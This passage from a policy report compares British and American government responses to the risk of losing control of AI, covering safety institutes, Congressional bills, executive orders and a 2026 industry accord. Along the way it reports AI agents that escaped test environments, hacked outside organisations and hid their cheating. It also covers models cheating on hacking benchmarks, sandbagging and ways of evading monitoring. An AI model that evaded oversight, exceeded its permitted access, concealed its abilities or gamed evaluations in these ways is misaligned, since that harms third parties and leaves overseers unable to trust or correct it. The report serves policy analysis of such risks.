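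Such tests are of little use if a model can hide what it would do. The agenda therefore gives a good deal of space to sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability or a tendency from its testers. A model might underperform because it recognises a test, or behave well until it has evidence that the date is past the testing period. It might also misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* runs is

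1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10 percent for 100 runs. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to raise the chance to 95 percent. A million users who each ran the model once would meet the behaviour about 1,000 times.

The AI Security Institute also works on remedies. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes two teams that work on loss of control. The control team designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them, and tests them by having stand-in models play the hostile AI. The institute also has an alignment team because it expects control methods to stop working once models pass a certain level of ability. The alignment team admits that no known technical remedy is reliable beyond AGI. A Challenge Fund offers academics and non-profits grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security.

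The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an accident at the institute in July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test. Researchers had given AI agents a hacking challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, and had run it 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs (about 8 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

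The testers had deliberately removed safeguards, so that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the incident shows that even specialists in dangerous behaviour can fail to contain it. The quick disclosure counts against the fear that security institutions will hide their failures, although the institute keeps some of its methods and research aims secret.

In November the institute's directors raised the concern with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter listed on the institute's website, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they told him that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would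 be adequate for much more capable systems, and stressed that they were highly uncertain.

Burnham made the letter public and adopted its argument. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his call for an international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The Budget had added £500 million, but this must also pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is unclear how much will fund work on control.

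The binding rules in Burnham's announcement were about cyberattacks. For example, a bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have the institute evaluate their models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had already questioned this reliance on goodwill after the July breakout at OpenAI. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

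### Chinese models and chemistry in the United States

CAISI gained access to more companies' models after it was renamed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release. A month later, President Trump ordered a voluntary review of certain new models before release, with security agencies designing the framework, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

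Several of the centre's main publications are about Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and in a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Budd (2026) credits it with finding significant security vulnerabilities in them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time (one whose weights anyone can download). Overall it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap of four to seven months in the cyber abilities of leading open models.

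The American evaluators also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the model seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but warns that people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards. These findings help officials judge how close China is to the United States and which models are unsafe to adopt, but not whether a model would resist correction by its own developer.

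The centre came closer to that question in a study of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a tool that searches the records of past tests for agents that took forbidden shortcuts. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI counted three times that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer online, and one time that its o3 model did. The numbers are small, and models had different numbers of attempts. But this cheating is misaligned behaviour, a mild version of what OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The centre did the study to make its measurements more accurate. It is not known to have published a test in 2026 of whether models evade oversight or resist shutdown.

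American officials chose misuse as the subject of a new test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tried it on about 30 models, the best of which answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This guidance also concerns what people do with models, since "uplift" is the extra help a person gets from AI.

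The centre had meanwhile lost much of its independence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2026 that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The assessment of GLM-5.2 still appeared in July, so the pause had at least one exception, for a Chinese model.

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the centre had been asked by November to report informally to a White House office. Staff had left, and the centre had no permanent director. One director had lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

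### Did the name matter?

Critics saw both changes as a retreat. Carvao (2025) described the American one as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the British one a significant departure from the institute's original mandate. AI Now worried instead that Britain was turning towards military use of AI models whose cyber vulnerabilities themselves threaten national security.

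Others saw continuity, including MacKenzie, whose *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the new American centre as the old institute's core mission under another name, with support from both parties. A security label can also protect an office by separating it from arguments about bias and free speech, as Kyle was careful to do. The best American evidence for this is Senator Budd's letter, which asked the White House to let the centre go on publishing and relied heavily on appeals to American leadership in AI and the dangers of Chinese models. But that argument protects a study of DeepSeek much better than it protects a study of whether American models resist shutdown.

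So far, events in Britain have supported those who expected the work to continue, while events in the United States have mostly supported Carvao's view. The institutes' names explain little of this difference. In autumn 2026 the US government renamed its centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The official remit on NIST's page for the centre repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

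The host ministry also explains little of the difference between the two institutes, since both grew up in civilian departments concerned with science and business, and the mandate mattered more. Kyle's statement to Parliament left room for dangers that come from models themselves, and the British institute hired people to study those dangers. Lutnick's wording, "such as", also left room for them, but his centre had a small budget, was losing staff and had political superiors with other priorities.

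Politics is probably the most important cause of the difference, because politicians decide mandates, budgets and senior appointments. The same British government ran the institute before and after its renaming, and a new prime minister then took up the institute's warning. In the United States, a new administration made the change because it wanted to undo its predecessor's rules. Britain also has fewer leading AI companies, so it has less to lose by being cautious. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the politicians and how much from having an industry to protect.

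### The four questions

| Question | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Named? | Yes, in its research agenda and its letter to the prime minister | No, in neither the 2025 remit nor the 2026 one |
| Binds own systems? | Tests by agreement with companies | Tests by agreement, aimed mostly at misuse |
| Resources? | Teams for control and alignment, and research grants | $10 million a year for everything it does |
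| Survives speed? | Outlasted a renaming and a change of prime minister, but has not had to hold up a model | Testing survived, while officials restricted publication |

The British government has absorbed concern about losing control of AI into its research and advice to ministers, but not yet into law. Burnham's response is recent and will face a harder test if the institute advises against releasing a model that ministers want for economic growth.

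The American government kept an office that tests domestic models and widened its access to them, but narrowed the office's focus to weapons, cyberattacks and Chinese competitors. The evidence that national security displaced concern about losing control of AI is weaker. Lutnick promised to free innovators from restrictive standards, but he did not announce the end of any work on control, and other agencies may be doing such work in secret.

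## Security bills in the US Congress

CAISI tests American models by agreement with their makers, because no federal law requires companies to submit them. Since April 2024 members of Congress have proposed several such laws, usually on grounds of national security. The proposals differ in the dangers they name and in what they would let the government do about a dangerous model. None has passed, but in December 2025 Congress passed a defence act that requires the Pentagon to study how advanced AI may develop.

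### A list of weapons

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jerry Moran, Jack Reed and Angus King sent the leaders of the Senate's working group on AI a plan for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of advanced models. King's office described it as the first congressional framework devoted entirely to extreme risks from such models (*King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, the senators' text as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, lists "biological, chemical, cyber, and nuclear threats".

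All four risks are mainly things that people might do with AI. A regulator could carry out the whole plan without asking whether a model resists correction. A month later, in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the senators for taking up extreme risks but asked them to add the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems, which could be catastrophic even when the people using them mean well.

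According to AGORA's summary, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, dated 19 December 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks. It would also have required developers to meet standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and prohibited the deployment of risky models. Although the bill's title emphasizes American dominance, these restrictions would have applied to American companies.

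It is less clear whether the bill covered loss of control. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie welcomed the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment", but under a subheading that repeated the four threats from April. Testers working from that list might find a misaligned model by chance, for example if it attacked a network without being told to, but they would have little reason to look for one that hides its abilities. The bill lapsed 15 days later, when that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

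### Seven ways to lose control

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, put the missing danger into a legal definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which they introduced on 29 September 2025, counts a situation as a "loss-of-control scenario" if an AI system does any of seven things:

1. acts against its instructions or programming;
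2. departs from rules that its designers or operators set;
3. changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
4. operates beyond its intended scope;
5. pursues goals other than the intended ones;
6. "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms";
7. "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

The sixth item is closest to what most experts mean by loss of control, and the fifth is misalignment. Only the last item mentions harm, so the first would arguably cover a chatbot that replies in French after a user asks for English. The breadth causes few problems in this bill, because the definition only determines what government testers look for, and testers should want to see early signs. The definition would be too broad to serve as a good trigger for emergency powers.

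The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding capabilities. The July 2026 breakout would meet both definitions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part in hacking the library Hugging Face. According to the article, they tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

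Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the Energy Department to estimate how likely each advanced system is to cause such incidents. The same tests would cover weaponization by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. A system counts as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times what outsiders estimate GPT-4's training took. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so the threshold could be out of date for years.

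Developers would have to take part in the programme from the time they prepare to train such a system, and give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that refused, or released a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

These are strong powers to obtain information, but the ban on deployment is weaker than it looks. It applies only to developers that don't cooperate with the tests, so a company that cooperated could release a model that had done very badly. "Deploy" also means giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not have applied inside OpenAI, where the July breakout began. A company would have to report an incident only if the department requested the information. Romney's bill probably covered too few dangers, but it would have kept a model that failed its review off the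 market.

Hawley and Blumenthal intended the tests as a basis for later legislation. The department would have to start them within 90 days and recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing, within 360 days. It would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, among them "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill provides no new money for any of this. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it penalizes withholding information, and predicts that it will turn into active regulation. That seems a fair reading of the sponsors' intentions. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

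### What became law

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces each year, is one of the few bills that Congress treats as must-pass. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, while others require standards for governing it.

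Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to the legal publication Lawfare, its tasks are to forecast AI development, assess how far adversaries are likely to get, analyse threats, write policies for reducing risk, and plan for systems such as AGI, which the act does not define. The committee could address loss of control under threats or risk reduction, but it could also complete every task by writing only about China's progress and the Pentagon's response.

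The act calls for senior defence officials. According to Congress Docket's summary, an earlier version, a separate bill from July 2025, named the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs, with the second-ranking officers of the military services among the members. Unlike a scientific advisory panel, officials of that rank can change budgets and orders. But they also lead the organisations that want AI soon, a conflict of interest like the one the Drell panel found in the nuclear safety committees.

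According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the defence secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026, and the committee has to meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon is not known to have announced the committee's formation, so it is unclear whether the secretary met the first deadline.

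Two other sections deal more directly with the safety of AI systems. Section 1533 sets up a Pentagon team that must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. This binds the government's own systems, but only those the military uses. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other states. Congress aimed the section at foreign spies, so any protection against a model escaping on its own would be a side benefit.

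The armed services committee sent the U.S. Senate a defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 15 June 2026, and no final act for that year was publicly known by early December. If Congress finishes the act in December, as usual, the steering committee's report will arrive too late to influence it, and the first defence act to draw on the report would be the one for fiscal 2028.

### A ban aimed at American companies

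Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The danger they describe comes from American laboratories. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breakout. The announcement also accuses the three companies of failing to keep earlier promises to stop if their systems became unsafe. That charge fits Anthropic less well because it delayed a training run later in September.

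*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. As Sanders and Casar summarise it, a system counts as superintelligent if it either matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Hawley and Blumenthal require three characteristics at once: long autonomous operation, human-level ability in most domains, and a potential to modify itself in ways that escape oversight. The first Sanders-Casar definition has no such condition about control, so it could arguably cover AI that already exists.

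The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the abilities to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, current models have another of the traits, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. It also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

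A researcher facing up to 20 years in prison needs to know which experiments are illegal, and "could lead to" gives very little guidance. That problem remains even if, as supporters could argue, a pause is meant to stop current work. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which assumes that engineers can remove them reliably.

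The bill is better targeted than Hawley and Blumenthal's in one respect, because it forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system, even inside the company that built it. It would therefore have applied to the models in the July breakout before they reached anyone else's computers.

The sponsors argue for the proposal in security terms. Casar said superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", while Sanders spoke of the future of humanity. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The proposal would also use export controls, which the United States usually directs at rivals, to keep anyone in the world from building superintelligence. The sponsors are trying to securitize superintelligence on behalf of both the United States and humanity,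 with exceptional measures that would apply first to American companies.

### The rival in the debate

The full bill appeared on 23 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The day before, President Trump had said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States led China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, both urged Trump to agree limits with Xi. Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". He mentioned only AI's "potential risks", not loss of control specifically, but he treated China as a necessary partner in reducing them.

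Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would seek such agreements with the State Department's help, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar's comment that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it does not address China.

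Other objections had little to do with a foreign rival. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called the ban a "profound mistake" mainly because advanced AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

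Senators from both parties have also described AI as a race. In November 2025, three Democratic and three Republican senators sponsored a resolution that presents American AI dominance as a critical national imperative, according to BillTrack50 (2025). Concern about losing control of AI also has bipartisan support, from Hawley and Blumenthal, so party alone does not predict which danger a senator will stress.

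Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the full ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, the process of AI building AI that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues, and suggested that it might attract Republicans. Its drafters will first have to define recursive self-improvement, because the original bill uses the term once and never defines it.

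### The four questions

| Question | Romney bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Fiscal 2026 defence act | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named? | Doubtful, since the plan behind it lists weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, in a very broad definition | AGI is named, and control is at most implied | Yes, as the reason for the bill |
| Binds own systems? | Ban on releasing risky models | Compulsory tests, whatever the results | Assessment of the Pentagon's own systems | Ban on superintelligence and a pause |
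| Resources? | A review office | A testing programme without new money | A committee and an assessment team | A cabinet department |
| Survives speed? | Lapsed | Stuck in committee as of June 2026 | Many provisions speed up adoption | Not tested in a vote |

Concern about losing control of AI appears in the bills that Congress has not passed. The enacted law treats it only as a question for military planners. It requires them to consider AGI but does not instruct them to find out whether companies can control the systems they are building.

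Displacement is harder to establish. Casar's account of the objections suggests that rivalry with China weakens support for restraint at home. But Congress has also struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, and a general reluctance to regulate may better explain that difficulty.

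## The US security directives of 2026

While bills on AI safety were pending in Congress, President Trump made policy on his own authority. Between June and September 2026 he signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, a memorandum on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, an order renaming AI, and a safety accord with six companies. During the same months OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, so the administration had examples of real failures of control while it was writing its security policy.

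### The memorandum of October 2024

President Biden had already made AI a national security matter in a memorandum of October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, its full title covers American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and AI's "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Biden told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. The tests had to cover whether a model could act maliciously on its own, as well as whether it could help people attack networks or make weapons. In a companion framework, also reproduced by AGORA, officials identified prohibited and "high-impact" uses of AI and kept military uses within a human chain of command.

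### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Trump's June order came after Anthropic decided, earlier in 2026, not to release its Mythos model generally because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to repair their own systems. The danger was misuse, and preventing people from using the model to attack a hospital or a bank depended on one company's judgement.

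Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He signed the order in private on 2 June. An earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to new models before publication, but the signed order asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Most of the rest seems to have stayed the same, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

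The lost 60 days matter more for open-ended tests, such as finding out whether a model conceals abilities or behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators need only a month to run a set of hacking challenges and count the successes.

### How the review works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets up a review in four steps.

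1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, helps to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
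4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Developers take part voluntarily at every stage. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the framework. Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If government testers found something alarming, they could warn the company, but the order gives them no power to hold the model back.

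The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency at Homeland Security lead the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI and has most of the government's experience in testing commercial models.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the policy as coming full circle 17 months after Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order. The return is partial, because Biden required developers to report on their largest training runs, while Trump only asks for access to models. But evaluators can learn more from 30 days with a model than from a company's report about it.

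*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies several gaps in the order. A major developer might decline to take part, the NSA might draw its criteria narrowly, or a month might be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, but the department had not specifically requested funding for it for 2027.

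The administration has not always relied on consent, however. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials were willing to take a valuable American system out of use, although they had just promised not to license such systems. A developer could not have predicted this from the order. "AI Governance by Phone Call" by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, which Pompilio cites, analyzes the order and its background.

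### Would it cover a model that acts against its operators?

The July breakout at OpenAI is a good test of the order because nobody had told the models to attack anyone. They would quite possibly have counted as covered frontier models, since they were able to break into a large online library, but outsiders cannot be sure because the NSA's threshold is classified. If they had qualified, it would have been because of their skill, and an equally skilled model that obeyed every instruction would have qualified too.

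The review would probably not have prevented the escape. The models got out while OpenAI was testing them internally, whereas the government's 30-day window comes just before release to partners. OpenAI could have consulted officials sooner but was not required to. Even with early access, evaluators using a benchmark of cyber capabilities would have learned that the models could hack, but not that they would do so without instructions.

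The criminal provisions fit the case no better. Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", largely under existing laws on hacking and fraud. The main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access. Engineers who give a model a test and then discover that it has broken into someone else's network to get the answers can argue that they did not intend the access. A class action against OpenAI may settle a similar question under a Californian computer crime law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs reject the agents' autonomy as a defence. If a court agrees, civil liability could cover accidents that the order's criminal section does not.

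Other parts of the order would protect against any intruder. A hospital that has repaired a security flaw is safer from a runaway AI agent as well as from a criminal gang, though protection from the agent is only a side benefit.

A threshold based on cyber capabilities would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking, even if it misled its evaluators or quietly sabotaged the research its developers use to check it. Such a model could be dangerous inside a company that lets AI do much of its research.

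### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly meant to get AI into use faster. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires security agencies to speed up the development and use of AI and to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

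NSPM-11 also requires the agencies to ensure that any systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law. The words "steerable" and "controllable" come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the June order. The requirement applies to the government's own systems, whereas most security documents focus on external threats.

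How much this requirement achieves depends on how agencies check it. "Designed to be" is a lenient standard, because designers can try to make a model controllable and fail, as OpenAI did when it tried to keep its models off the internet. There is no accepted measure of how controllable a model is. Congress created a Pentagon team to assess major military AI systems, but it has until 2028 to do so. An official under orders to deploy quickly will be tempted to accept the supplier's assurance. The Pentagon's January strategy made that easier by ranking the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

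Trump also told defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. This help could include joint testing and research. Officials could use the joint testing to look for models that resist control, but they could equally limit it to checking defences against spying and theft.

### Undisclosed measures in August

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials were working with AI companies on secret safety measures in response to models that had got past their limits. Lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", and technology companies were pitching ideas that would keep federal contracts coming.

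This is the best evidence that concern about failures of control, and not only about human attackers, had reached the top of the government. It is hard to weigh because the measures are secret. They might restrain the models, protect federal networks, or merely specify whom a company should call after an escape. Secrecy may stop someone from repeating an escape, but it also prevents other developers from copying the safeguards.

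The lawmakers' complaint is strong, because measures that officials negotiate after one incident need not bind the next company or survive a change of staff at the White House. The contracts let the government demand safeguards without a new law, but officials who want the most advanced models in every security agency will find it hard to stop buying those models.

### The renaming order

On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition and asked Congress to put the new term into law.

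Changing a name doesn't remove any safeguards, but it could make one kind of danger harder to discuss. If the law called a spam filter "superintelligence", anyone drafting a ban on actual superintelligence would need another word or a long definition. An official who heard a warning about superintelligence might reasonably think that the country already had it and had come to no harm.

The 60 days ended on 28 November. A week later, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" and that people disagreed about what the new term meant. On 4 December, Trump told reporters that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for being "a little bit careful". Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage and is now Meta's chief AI officer, had recently been much more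 specific, saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

### The accord, clause by clause

The same day, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a short "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It followed the calls by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also connects the commitment's wording to that summer's disclosures, which by then included four cases at Anthropic.

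**Internal controls.** Each company promises "to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It also promises to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clause, the most important in the accord, covers the July breakout directly, because "unintended" describes a model doing something its makers did not want. Since the monitoring includes training, it also applies to models before release, where the June order is weakest. But the signatories tie the monitoring to "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and do not mention deception, resistance to shutdown or AI that improves itself.

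A team inside each company has to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Its value depends on whether executives listen. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

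The company picks an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are working as intended. The signatories set no minimum level of access for the auditor and do not require the findings to be published.

A board committee of independent directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company addresses their findings, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Unlike a safety team, directors can overrule a chief executive, though they may hesitate to do so at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes.

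The safeguards on the Goldsboro bomb were not independent of each other, and the accord's four layers may not be either, since they could all depend on the same monitoring. Suppose that the monitoring misses one misbehaving model in five. If each of the other layers looked for itself and was just as likely to miss it, the chance of a model getting past all four would be

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent.

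If the other layers only examined what the monitoring had recorded, the chance would stay close to 20 percent. That figure may be the more accurate one unless auditors run their own tests, because the three outer layers exist mainly to check the controls.

The accord requires a company that finds a problem to remedy it, but not to pause training or withhold a model in the meantime. It also sets no limits on the rate of progress, although Amodei had asked for agreed limits a few weeks earlier. He called the accord only "a start", Basu reports, whereas Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

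Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledged that turning the commitments into law over time might make sense. Trump still opposes legislation, according to Duball. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. A promise can still have some force if customers, investors and courts hold a company to it, but a company under competitive pressure can decide for itself what counts as "robust" controls.

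### Security agencies taking up the concern, or cyber misuse by another route?

The US government was arguably learning to take loss of control seriously. In June its main policy concerned hackers. After models escaped in July, officials negotiated safety measures with their developers, and in September the president signed a document about alignment and unintended access. Recent models escaped by hacking, so the NSA may be measuring the ability that matters most at present. Its staff know more about intrusion than almost anyone, and might secretly test whether models attack without instructions.

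The texts fit displacement better than absorption. The Congressional Research Service sees the June order as continuing a shift from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting it from outside attack. Trump's remarks in September also suggest displacement. He said that he expected the models to serve good purposes and that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them", naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies pursue people who misuse a model, which does not address the risk of a model escaping from a test.

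Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for severe loss of control help to show where the two views differ: a model needs the capability to undermine control, the opportunity, and the tendency to do so. The NSA's benchmark measures one of the necessary capabilities, and repairing software flaws reduces a model's opportunities. The government left companies to deal with the tendency, under an accord without penalties. In 2024, Biden's officials had at least asked government testers to look at malicious behaviour that a model might carry out autonomously.

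### The four questions

| Question | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named? | No, only cyber capabilities and human attackers | Partly, in the word "controllable" | Partly, as alignment and unintended access |
| Binds own systems? | Voluntary review of American models | Yes, for systems that security agencies adopt | Promises by American companies, without enforcement |
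| Resources? | A classified benchmark and existing budgets | No known money for work on control | The companies' own teams, auditors and directors |
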